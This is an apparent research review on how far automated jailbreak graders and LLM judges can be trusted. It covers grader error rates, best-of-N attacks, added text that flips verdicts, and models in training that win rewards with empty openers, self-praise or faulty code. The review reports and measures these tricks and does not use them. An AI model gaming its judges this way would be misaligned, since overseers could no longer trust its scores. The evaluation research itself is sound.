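In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four graders on 596 responses from the validation set of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response as harmful or not, and Gao took the majority label as the truth. One grader was HarmBench's own classifier, a model built only for labelling responses. The other three were small chat models given a short prompt to judge whether the response complied with the request.

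In the table, precision and recall refer to responses labelled harmful.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | ASR on these responses | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The human labellers called 270 of the responses (45%) harmful. This count and the last two columns are calculated from Gao's published rates. The same responses would therefore give an ASR anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on the grader.

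Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the grader's precision. This works for the classifier, which misses almost nothing, but not for Qwen2.5-3B, which missed 254 harmful responses, as Gao acknowledges. Dividing by recall as well would give 45% for every grader in the table, but only because the error rates were measured on the same responses. On new responses, correcting Qwen2.5-3B's ASR would rely on a recall estimated from the 16 of 270 harmful responses it caught, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 9.4%. That alone would make the corrected ASR uncertain by a factor of about 2.5.

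Gao concludes that the two kinds of grader fail in opposite ways, with the classifier flagging too much and the chat models missing harm. The evidence that these three chat models have low recall is strong, but the evidence for the rest of the contrast is weaker. The classifier wrongly flagged 52 of the 326 harmless responses, only slightly more than the 41 that Phi-3.5-mini wrongly flagged. Gao tested only one dedicated classifier and no large chat model. He also did not tune the chat models' prompts, which might have raised their recall.

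The chat models were also easy to mislead. Gao took responses that each grader had correctly called harmful and added harmless text around them, leaving the harmful part intact. At least one kind of added text changed the verdict on 57% of them for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and all 16 for Qwen2.5-3B, but only 3.4% for the classifier. However, a search that used the classifier's internal values changed 21 of 30 verdicts. Harmless text can also mislead a grader in an ordinary evaluation, without any attack, because a model that habitually apologises and then complies would look safer than it is.

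### The same classifier on harder responses

The HarmBench classifier labelled 90% of Gao's responses correctly, with a false-positive rate of 16%. These results probably overstate its accuracy, because the responses come from a set built to validate it. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), its false-positive rate was 26.8%, largely because it flagged many of 100 harmless examples.

The HarmBench grader did far worse in an audit by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They used 6,642 human-verified labels on four models' answers to HarmBench requests. For one comparison, they balanced harmful and harmless responses within every pairing of model and attack, which left 2,746 responses on which guessing would score 50%. On direct requests, with no attack, the grader's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 58% for those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma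 model.

Schwinn and colleagues attribute grading errors to three differences between adversarial evaluations and the data on which developers validate graders. Attacks distort how responses read. Each target model has its own style, and smaller models' answers were somewhat harder to grade. The type of harm also matters, since subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. These effects interact, so a grader's accuracy on an attack against one model is a poor guide to its accuracy on the same attack against another.

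Changing the grader's threshold would not have fixed this. For the grader JailJudge, Schwinn and colleagues calculated the chance that a random harmful response gets a higher score than a random harmless one. On Llama's answers, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks; random scores would give 0.5. Averaging several graders' scores did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings either.

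These figures need a large qualification because Schwinn and colleagues kept only responses that StrongREJECT, another automated grader, had marked positive. They mention this when discussing why harmfulness was high from the start of the attacks. The filter would have removed many plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to grade. A grader that agreed with StrongREJECT on every response would score exactly 50% on a balanced sample of what remained, however accurate it was on unfiltered responses. The "coin flip" in the title therefore describes accuracy on responses that one grader had already marked positive. Accuracy should be higher on the full set of responses, refusals included.

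But the filtered figure is the relevant one for a verifier, which also receives only what a judge has passed. A verifier that did as well as Gao's classifier on a general sample could do much worse in use.

### How the correction reorders attacks

Evaluations usually count an attack as successful on a request if the grader flags any of the resulting responses. This favours best-of-N sampling, which sends many variations of a request until one works, because even a small false-positive rate makes a false alarm likely after enough attempts (see the earlier calculation for repeated search).

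Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each attack's ASR by the grader's precision on that attack. In one case, best-of-N sampling went from the highest ASR of all the attacks to the lowest. Suppose, for example, that the grader flags best-of-N as successful on 90% of requests but only 30% of those flags are right, while it flags another attack on 60% of requests and 80% of those flags are right. The corrected rates would be 27% for best-of-N and 48% for the other attack, reversing their order.

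The corrected figure is a fair estimate of how often best-of-N's flagged responses were harmful, but it probably underestimates what the attack can do. A search that stops at a false alarm misses any harmful response it might have found later with a better grader. The recommended remedy is to collect several flagged responses for each request. At 30% precision, five flagged responses would include at least one harmful response 83% of the time if the grader's errors were independent. Errors on the same request tend to repeat, so the real figure is likely to be lower.

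It is less clear that refining an attack makes it better at exploiting the graders' weaknesses. If it did, grader scores should rise as the attack is refined while human-rated harmfulness stays flat. Schwinn and colleagues found no consistent rise in either. Their data fit a simpler account, in which attacks get past the model's refusal early and the grader then makes mistakes at a roughly steady rate, so more attempts still produce more false alarms.

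### What easy-to-judge benchmarks leave out

Schwinn and colleagues built two datasets from their labels. For ReliableBench, they ranked 100 harmful behaviours by how accurately the graders had judged them and kept the top 41. The graders' average accuracy was 57% on the full set (53% according to one caption) and 70% on the 41, so three in ten labels were still wrong. The 70% may be too high, because some behaviours probably made the top 41 by luck, and the graders would be less accurate on new responses to them.

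The larger drawback is that ReliableBench drops 59 behaviours because graders judge them badly, regardless of how dangerous they are. If propaganda is hard for graders to recognise, the selection will tend to remove it, and a model that writes propaganda freely could still get a good score. ReliableBench suits comparisons between attacks, where consistent measurement matters most. An estimate of a model's overall safety needs to include the other 59 behaviours, with people labelling them if necessary.

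The second dataset, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 responses that at most one grader labelled correctly. To check that these were hard for graders in general, Schwinn and colleagues left out one grader at a time and tested it on responses that all the others had got wrong. Three of the graders, with overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, were right on only 17% to 30% of such responses. If their errors had been unrelated, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. Some of this overlap could come from a shared tendency to label responses harmful, which would make every grader fail on the same harmless responses. Whatever the cause, another grader of the same kind would have been a poor verifier. On several behaviours, the graders agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

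### Replacing the evaluator in a vulnerability scanner

Companies often measure attack success rate (ASR) with a vulnerability scanner, a program that sends a model thousands of stored attacks and counts the successes. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman et al., 2026) examines Garak, a widely used open-source scanner. About 82% of Garak's built-in evaluators follow fixed rules, such as searching for stock refusal phrases. If a model refuses using different phrases, the scanner can count the attack as a success.

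One study ran 25 categories of attack on three models, collected about 23,000 responses, and labelled each one with both Garak's default evaluators and Grok-4.1. The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In the "Misleading" category, they differed on 97%.

Disagreement on individual responses does not always change the ASR, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports two rounds of human labels for the same 400 dialogues. The first round marked 184 dialogues as unhelpful and 162 as harmful, and the second marked 183 and 170, but agreement on individual dialogues was only moderate (Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.50). Cancellation is rarely complete when disagreement passes 50%, and Erez and colleagues found that the choice of evaluator could change some ASRs by more than 20 percentage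 points.

To find out which evaluator was right, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a verifier for the 22 unstable categories. They gave it the attack's goal, the prompt and the response, but not the earlier labels. Garak's evaluators matched the verifier's labels on 72% of responses, and Grok-4.1 matched them on 89%. Erez and colleagues describe this as raising reliability from 72% to 89%, where "reliability" means agreement with the verifier. The gain comes from replacing Garak's evaluators with Grok-4.1, and the verifier is used only to measure it.

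The 89% therefore depends on the verifier's accuracy. The first author labelled 200 responses, and GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of his labels ($\kappa = 0.85$). It wrongly reported a successful attack 10 times and missed a successful attack 4 times. If it is wrong on 7% of all responses, Grok's true accuracy is between 82% and 96%, and that of Garak's evaluators is between 65% and 79%, depending on which responses the verifier got wrong. Grok stays ahead even in the worst case. But 14 errors in 200 labels are also consistent with a true error rate of 11%, and at that rate the worst case would put Garak's evaluators ahead. Grok would have to share nearly all of GPT-5.2's mistakes for that to happen, which is unlikely, though two language models that judge responses by their meaning will probably share some.

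The comparison is weaker within single categories, because 200 labels over 25 categories average only eight each. Four of the verifier's ten false alarms were in the "Encoding" category, where it counted partial decoding as full success, so the scores there (72% for Garak, 74% for Grok) are very little evidence of which evaluator is better. "Misleading" is a much clearer case, because Garak's default evaluator agreed with the verifier on only 2% of responses and would have agreed on nearly all of them if its labels were reversed.

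In four categories, Garak's rules agreed with the verifier more often than Grok did. Replacing only the 17 evaluators where the gain was largest gave 89.9% agreement, slightly more than replacing all 22. A majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 reached 88.1%, below Grok alone. Erez and colleagues chose and scored the replacements with the same verifier labels, so the small advantage of selective replacement may not hold on new data.

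### Asking the same grader again

Grading each response several times is much cheaper than hiring people to label it. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested repeated grading with two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on four kinds of attack against five small to mid-sized open models. They counted an attack as successful only if the grader returned "harmful" every time. Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations.

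The size of the drop depended on the grader's temperature, which controls how random its output is. At temperature zero, ten verdicts gave the same ASR as one. At the highest setting, one attack's ASR under the ten-verdict rule was 32%, compared with 86% at zero. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same. The precision of these figures is hard to judge, because one passage describes an evaluation set of ten prompts and the appendix gives 1,000.

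Monteuuis and colleagues had no hand-labelled responses, so their results do not establish either of their conclusions, that a single verdict overstates attack success and that a response which passes every check is harmful. If the grader calls a particular response harmful with probability $q$, ten verdicts will all be "harmful" with probability $q^{10}$. Repeated grading can estimate $q$ very precisely, but the calculation does not include the response's true label.

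| Response | Chance of "harmful", one verdict | Majority of 9 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, usually recognised | 90% | 99.9% | 35% |
| Harmless, consistently misread | 95% | over 99.9% | 60% |
| Harmless, occasionally misread | 30% | 10% | 0% |

A majority vote helps with the first and last responses, where the grader is right more often than not. On the one it consistently misreads, the vote raises the chance of error from 95% to nearly 100%. The all-of-ten rule removes most random false alarms, but it also discards two-thirds of the harmful responses in the first row and keeps most responses like the one in the second. Much of the 12- to 24-point drop could therefore be real successes that the stricter rule discarded.

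Setting the temperature to zero has the same limit, because it can make a grader more consistent but not more accurate. *Reliability without Validity* found judges that gave almost the same results when rerun (a reliability above 0.95) but were still strongly biased by the order of the answers. A judge that always picked the first answer, for example, would be perfectly repeatable. With commercial models, a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee consistency either. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each, Haiku 4.5's outputs were identical 98.5% of the time, but Sonnet 4.6's only 58.5%.

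### How far people agree

All of these audits either treat human labels as the truth or use them to check a model whose labels are treated as the truth. How reasonable this is depends heavily on the responses being labelled. In *JailbreakBench*, three experts agreed on about 95% of 200 jailbreak responses. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and they agreed on whether a prompt was harmful with a $\kappa$ of only 0.55. The responses in an adversarial evaluation are more like these prompts, since each one has misled a judge or may have done so.

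Cohen's $\kappa$ can mislead in the other direction. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

When nearly every response has the same label, $p_e$ is almost as high as $p_o$ and $\kappa$ falls close to zero. *AdversaBench* (2026) expects this problem in evaluations of weak models that fail nearly every test. Gao encountered it when two people checked 80 of the reframed responses to confirm they were still harmful. The annotators agreed on 75. If both had called those 75 harmful and the five disagreements had split three to two, $\kappa$ would be −0.03 despite 94% agreement. Gao reported the raw agreement for this reason. Evaluators with unbalanced labels can avoid the problem by reporting agreement separately for the responses that a third person labels harmful and those that person labels harmless.

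High agreement can also hide that people were answering different questions. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) required a successful response to be both harmful and relevant to the request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also required enough technical detail for an expert to assess. The verifier in *When Scanners Lie* could count a response as successful if it merely "advances" the attacker's goal. A vague but willing answer might fail the second definition and pass the third, so an ASR of 40% under one definition can't be compared with 40% under another. Detailed guidelines for each request reduce this problem. In *GuidedBench*, they cut the variance between automated evaluators by at least 76%, though people still have to decide whether the guidelines describe the right thing.

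### Blinding the annotators

Annotators are open to suggestion, much as models are, so evaluators should hide the same details from them as from a verifier model. Two authors labelled 2,000 responses for the perplexity study without knowing which attack or model had produced them. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a study of attacks on web-browsing agents, reviewers saw 1,584 runs in random order without the agent's name, and the automated judge's ASR labels matched theirs 90.66% of the time. *DANGERLENS* (2026) also hid the judge's score. Hiding the score matters most in an audit, because annotators who anchor on it make the judge look more accurate than it is.

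Rechecking only the disagreements has a similar effect. *AI Security Leaderboard* compared three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 attempts, then had people blindly relabel and settle the cases where the evaluators and the human labels differed. Blind relabelling was the right choice, but limiting it to disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the evaluators and the people shared. For example, if agreement had started at 85% and relabelling had reversed a third of the disputed human labels, agreement would have risen to 90% without correcting any shared mistakes.

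Majority votes are also vulnerable to shared mistakes. If three people each mislabel 10% of responses independently, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But in two of the five disagreements in Gao's check, the annotator who called a harmful response harmless had been misled by the refusal at the start, as the chat models had been. If two of three annotators are misled this way, the majority label is wrong, and a verifier that correctly calls the response harmful is scored as wrong.

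*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports evidence of systematic human errors. Three language models working from the same written definitions were unanimous more often than three human annotators in all three categories of harm examined. The researchers also read all 91 conversations where the human and model majorities differed on the user's intent, and found two recurring kinds of annotator error, one of which was reacting to the surface of a conversation. This reading is better evidence than the models' unanimity, which is weak evidence by itself because models share errors, but the readers had also written the definitions.

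A majority vote also records a 2–1 split and a unanimous decision as the same label. *Who Pays the Price?* had its reviewers discuss split cases until they agreed, which may improve the labels but lets one confident person decide them. An evaluator could give readers more information by recording the splits and reporting a verifier's accuracy separately for unanimous and split responses. A verifier's error is much less serious when reviewers disagree about the response themselves.

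### What human errors do to a verifier's score

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a simple correction for accuracy measured against imperfect labels, which also shows how human errors affect a verifier's score. If the verifier is right with probability $a$, the human labels are right with probability $h$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

If human labels are 93% accurate, a perfect verifier would agree with them on only 93% of responses. A verifier that is right 95% of the time would agree on 88.7%, if its errors were independent of the annotator's. The 93% agreement in *When Scanners Lie* could therefore come from a perfect verifier and an annotator who is wrong 7% of the time. It could also come from a less accurate verifier that shares some of the annotator's errors, since shared errors count as agreement.

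The claim that an LLM judge is "as good as a human" is hard to interpret when it rests on agreement with human labels. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two LLM judges agreed with three human annotators at least as closely as the annotators agreed with one another, on 80 balanced examples. If the errors of the judges and annotators were all independent, the judges would be at least as accurate as a typical annotator. But judges that had learned the most common human mistakes could reach the same level of agreement while being less accurate.

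Human labelling errors reduce measured recall most when exploits are rare. Suppose 1,000 responses contain 100 exploits and a verifier labels every response correctly, but the people checking it mislabel 5% of the exploits and 5% of the genuine responses. They will label 140 responses as exploits, of which 95 are exploits and 45 are genuine. Measured against these labels, the verifier finds 95 of 140 exploits, so its apparent recall is only 68%, while its apparent precision is still 95%.

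Errors like these might partly explain why the evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of the biology responses that people had labelled as successful attacks, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. The annotators were experts in attacking models but not in biology, so they may have labelled some responses as successful attacks that only looked dangerous. Alternatively, the evaluators may be worse at judging biology responses. Telling these explanations apart would require labels from biologists.

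The Rogan–Gladen correction does not remove this kind of error. The perfect verifier in the example correctly flags 10% of responses. Entering its apparent recall and false-positive rate into the formula changes that 10% to 14%, the share that people labelled as exploits. A second person's blind check of those 140 responses would catch most of the 45 mistakes among them if that person's errors were independent of the first's. This would take far less work than relabelling all 1,000, but a sample of the other 860 would still be needed to find exploits that the first person missed.

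## Experiments in which the truth is known by construction

Audits of automated graders depend on somebody's assessment of each response, which can be wrong. Some researchers avoid this problem by building tasks in which they know beforehand which responses deserve a low score. For example, a single colon doesn't solve a maths problem, so a grader that marks it correct has made an error. Researchers can measure the grader's error rate by counting such cases. Few realistic tasks allow this, though, and in some of these experiments a model still supplies part of the answer key.

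### Responses with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a failed training run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

Zhao and colleagues then gave ten responses of this kind to a range of judges, on five sets of questions. Four of the responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers, three of them in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and the response, and output yes or no. None of the ten responses contains an answer, so every yes is an error. They call the share of yeses a false-positive rate, but "acceptance rate" avoids confusion with a verifier's false positives.

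Zhao and colleagues highlight that GPT-4o accepted responses without words at rates of up to 35%, and that General-Verifier, a model built for checking answers, accepted a blank space 66.8% of the time. Their full results include higher rates. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of a set of school arithmetic problems, and General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of a set of competition problems.

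| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Average acceptance of empty responses | Highest acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, a human-labelled test for judges that are given a reference answer, but Qwen accepted empty responses more than four times as often. Checking both models on ordinary answers would not have revealed this difference.

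Some common remedies made things worse. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts raised its average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Withholding the question worked much better, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder maths, though only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Perhaps a judge given the question starts solving it and fails to check whether the response contained an answer. Judges often need the question for general reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving it out only for maths.

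Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to reject empty responses, by adding 20,000 opening sentences, cut from longer solutions and labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted each empty response at most 2.9% of the time on every set of questions, and its accuracy on ordinary answers was 94.5%. The openers in the test were not in the training data but closely resembled it, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of exploits.

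Later judges have fewer of these weaknesses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two Qwen models released in 2026 with 14 strings on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each string at most 1.5% of the time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly everything except a lone opening brace, which it accepted as the correct answer to 84.7% of the problems.

### Which weakness training finds

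A judge can have a serious flaw that a model in training never discovers. Lyu and colleagues proposed that two quantities together decide which flaw training exploits first: how often the model already writes a given pattern ($p$), and how often the judge accepts it ($a$). With $N$ responses per training step, the expected number of undeserved rewards is

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,a$$

In their experiments $N$ was 256. A pattern that the model writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time would earn about 6 rewards per step. A pattern that the model writes only 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time would earn about 0.7. Training is therefore less likely to find the second pattern, even though it is the judge's worse flaw.

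Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on maths problems with an LLM judge as its only source of reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the model, compared each final answer with the answer key. It agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. On its own, the model wrote the patterns in question only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted them in a preliminary round of fine-tuning, at rates from 0.3% to 4%, and then trained against seven judges.

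Training exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest acceptance rate in only 6, and the highest frequency in only 2. In six more runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was lower in one of exposure's two factors, acceptance rate or frequency. Training exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six. Exposure also predicted the result correctly in three of four runs in which they blocked one pattern to imitate a patch. It did not predict what happened after the first pattern was exploited, and in several runs a pattern with a higher acceptance rate later took over.

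All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method rewards each response relative to the others that the model writes for the same problem, so a single cheat that the judge accepts gets a high relative reward when most of the others fail. An accepted cheat influenced training about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. A more accurate judge did not prevent exploitation. On hard problems, the trained model exploited a judge with 97.9% balanced accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model from which that judge was built, which had 93.3%, in only one.

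Because the researchers planted the patterns, these runs show which candidate wins but not how often exploitation starts by itself. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. But it did start by itself in Zhao and colleagues' failed run, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 5 of 10 training runs on maths collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Exposure may also be a poor guide to evaluations with a deliberate attacker, because a model told to defeat a criterion can write things it would never produce by habit.

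### Questions that the evidence cannot answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses plausible answers that don't deserve credit, which are harder to recognise than empty responses. Each of its 169 main tasks combines a few documents with a question that presses for a firm conclusion the documents don't support. An honest answer has to explain this, so any answer that gives the requested conclusion is wrong.

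In one task, the documents report no trials of ivermectin for preventing COVID-19 and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. The answer nevertheless had to give one exact probability that the drug prevents these outcomes. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the probability was zero. An attacker that answered 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

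Qin and colleagues test rubrics written by eleven models that see only the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then reads a rubric and writes an attack, an answer intended to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judges that answer. A separate call to Opus 5 acts as the verifier, using a certificate that specifies what an honest answer to the question must include and must not claim. An attack is an exploit if it scores at least as high as a prepared honest answer and the verifier finds that it violates the certificate.

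On 150 tasks, the attacker exploited between 8% and 26% of rubrics, depending on the model that wrote them. On 45 harder tasks, selected because at least two of three reference models had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%.

The certificates that Qin and colleagues call machine-checkable are checked by a language model reading prose. The researchers know by construction that the question has no supported answer, but deciding whether a long, carefully worded response oversteps the evidence still requires judgement. The certificates can also be wrong. One of the researchers inspected all 169, and an early version of the certificate for a question about vitamin D allowed a confident "no" that the evidence did not support.

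### How much of the exploit rate comes from the verifier

To test how much the choice of judge mattered, Qin and colleagues had Haiku, Sonnet and Opus score the same 60 attacks. Changing the judge altered none of the exploit verdicts. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 10 of the verdicts could have changed. An exploit requires both a high score and a violation, and the verifier had found no violation in the other 50 attacks. (The score comparison changed for four of those 50, but this didn't affect their verdicts.) A new judge that changes 26% of such verdicts on average would still have a 5% chance of changing none of the 10.

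The judge made little difference to the full results either. Among 2,100 attacks with surviving records, the verifier found 522 violations. The score requirement removed only eight of these, leaving 514 that counted as exploits. The reported exploit rate is therefore almost equal to the share of attacks that the verifier flags, and nearly all of the verifier's errors carry over into it.

To measure the effect of changing the verifier, Qin and colleagues had different verifiers check the same 45 attacks, which GPT-5.5 had written against Opus 5's rubrics. They kept the certificates and the judge's scores the same. Each verifier also checked the 45 prepared honest answers, without knowing which answers were attacks.

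| Verifier | Attacks labelled as exploits | Honest answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 (33.3%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 (75.6%) | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 (66.7%) | 0 |

The exploit rate more than doubled with no change in the attacks. Leniency towards a related model doesn't explain the gap, since Sol flagged the most attacks and comes from the same developer as the attacker. All three verifiers flagged the 15 attacks that Opus flagged. A majority flagged 28, and at least one flagged 36. Agreement can't confirm that the 15 were exploits, because all three verifiers read the same certificates and would repeat any mistake in them.

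The three honest answers that Sol rejected all conflicted with their certificates, which may help explain the disagreement. One left out required cautions, another credited a figure to the wrong source, and the third omitted a required number. Since a certificate covers omissions as well as false claims, a strict verifier may flag an honest but incomplete answer that a more lenient one passes. Some of the verifiers' explanations concerned overall honesty and others concerned missing items, though a model's explanation may not reveal what caused its verdict.

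One of the benchmark's authors also labelled 40 answers without seeing the verifier's labels, the certificate checklist or which answers were attacks. The author agreed with Opus on 38 of the 40 ($\kappa = 0.89$): all 13 of the prepared honest answers, which are the easy cases, and 25 of the 27 attacks.

This check gives some support to Opus's exploit rate, the lowest of the three. Opus had passed 13 of the attacks on the sheet, and the author called one of them dishonest. At that rate, Opus would have missed two or three exploits among the 30 attacks it passed in the verifier comparison, or ten at the upper end of the 95% interval. Ten more would raise Opus's count from 15 exploits to 25, still below Gemini's 30 and Sol's 34. But the author labelled different answers from those in the comparison, and nobody has checked whether a second person would label them the same way. Someone working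 without the certificate might also apply the same broad idea of honesty as Opus, whereas Sol applied the written requirements.

Without a verifier, a scoring rule can count correct answers as successful attacks, as another of Qin and colleagues' experiments shows. They included 48 questions that the documents do answer, to check that rubrics don't simply reward refusals. On 12 of these, they asked an attacker to write a persuasive refusal for each of three rubrics. In 11 of the 36 attempts, the attacker declined to do this and gave the correct answer. These counted as successful attacks because they scored at least as high as the prepared correct answer. None of the 25 genuine attempts succeeded.

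Rubrics derived directly from the certificates allowed no exploits on the 45 harder tasks. This result is partly circular, because the judge and verifier work from the same text. But it shows that a judge as small as Haiku can resist these attacks if it is given a description of an honest answer.

### Hidden tests for code

Evaluators can check whether computer code works by running it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) split the tests for four small Python tasks into a visible set and a hidden set. Half of each program's score came from the visible tests and half from an LLM judge. The hidden tests served as the verifier and did not affect the score.

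The attacker was an ordinary search that ran for 12 rounds. In each round, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs, and the two with the highest scores became the starting point for the next round. Nobody told the model to cheat. The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, configured as the documentation of a widely used evaluation package recommends. Gozel counted a program as a failure of the evaluation if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

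One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. These programs merged (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. The judge cited the line of code responsible as a reason for full marks. Correct and faulty programs gave the same results on every visible test, so those tests could not correct the judge's error.

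Gozel then tried commit-first judging, in which the judge solves the task before it sees any candidate and accepts only candidates that match its solution. In an earlier study that Gozel cites, judges that reasoned step by step with the candidate in view accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, while judges that committed first accepted 1.2%.

| Task | Wrong programs with high scores, ordinary judging | Same, commit-first judging |
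|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

The other two tasks were too easy to test anything, because the model wrote correct programs from the first round.

Committing first made results on the duration task worse because the judge's own solution was wrong. It accepted badly formed durations, so candidates with the same fault matched it and got high scores. In one run, the final programs passed two-thirds of the hidden checks, as the judge's solution did, but their average score was 0.99. The other run recovered to 95.8%. Committing first keeps a candidate's presentation from influencing the judge, but it doesn't correct errors the judge makes unaided, and the judge then rewards candidates that share those errors.

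Gozel suggests finding such cases in advance by asking the judge to solve each task and running the hidden tests on its answers. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, which fits the result. It solved the interval task only once in three attempts, but commit-first judging worked perfectly there in two runs. Those runs may have been lucky. The judge commits to a single solution per run, so if its true success rate is one in three, the chance of two correct solutions is one in nine. Three attempts are also too few to measure a success rate reliably.

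The same trial showed that the stronger model is not always the better judge. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, and under ordinary judging only 4 of the 96 programs from the search fooled it. This was a single run. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the tests and the records of every candidate, so others can recompute the results.

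### How hidden tests go wrong

Hidden tests are verifiers too, and Gozel measured their errors before relying on them. The tests caught 15 of 16 deliberately broken programs. They missed one that altered its input list, because the list in the relevant test was already in order. Gozel also found two hidden checks for requirements that weren't in the task description. Removing them changed none of the failure counts but lowered the average correctness of the interval programs from 0.68 to 0.52 in one run.

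In larger test suites, errors of the second kind can be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that a longer test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of the disputed programs were wrong, so the longer suite would have had a precision of roughly 50% as a verifier on those programs. Extra tests written by a language model can also be unreliable. In another study they cite, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected a solution known to be correct.

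Tests and LLM verifiers also detect different things. A test catches a wrong output however persuasive the program's comments are, which is how Gozel's hidden test suite caught a bug that the judge had praised. But a failed test doesn't show whether the model cheated or made an honest mistake, and a program that copies stored answers may pass every test whose answer it has stored. A reader of the code could notice the copying. A Verified Fool Rate depends only on whether the score was undeserved, so tests are enough if they cover the task well. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is cheating also needs a person or an LLM to read the code.

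### Planted preferences

When no test or certificate exists, researchers can build a known flaw into the judge and track its effect. Wang and colleagues did this with CHERRL, the training environment used in their self-praise experiment. One language model scores each response against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds a particular feature. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see whether a rising total comes from higher rubric scores or from the bonus.

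They planted four preferences, one at a time, while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two kinds of task. The table gives the training step at which exploitation began.

| Planted preference | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Warm closing phrases | never | 68 |
| A particular layout | 301 | never |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The step at which exploitation starts in each run depends on how much of the bonus counts as exploitation. Across 12 thresholds, the start ranged from step 301 to step 443 in the layout run, but varied by fewer than 15 steps in most of the others.

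Wang and colleagues suggest that the model did not learn to exploit two of the preferences within the length of these runs because it rarely wrote that way on those tasks. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that a flaw matters only if the model produces the pattern often enough to be rewarded for it. Exploitation also tended to begin earlier when the planted feature had appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones at the start of training, although with six runs this pattern is only suggestive.

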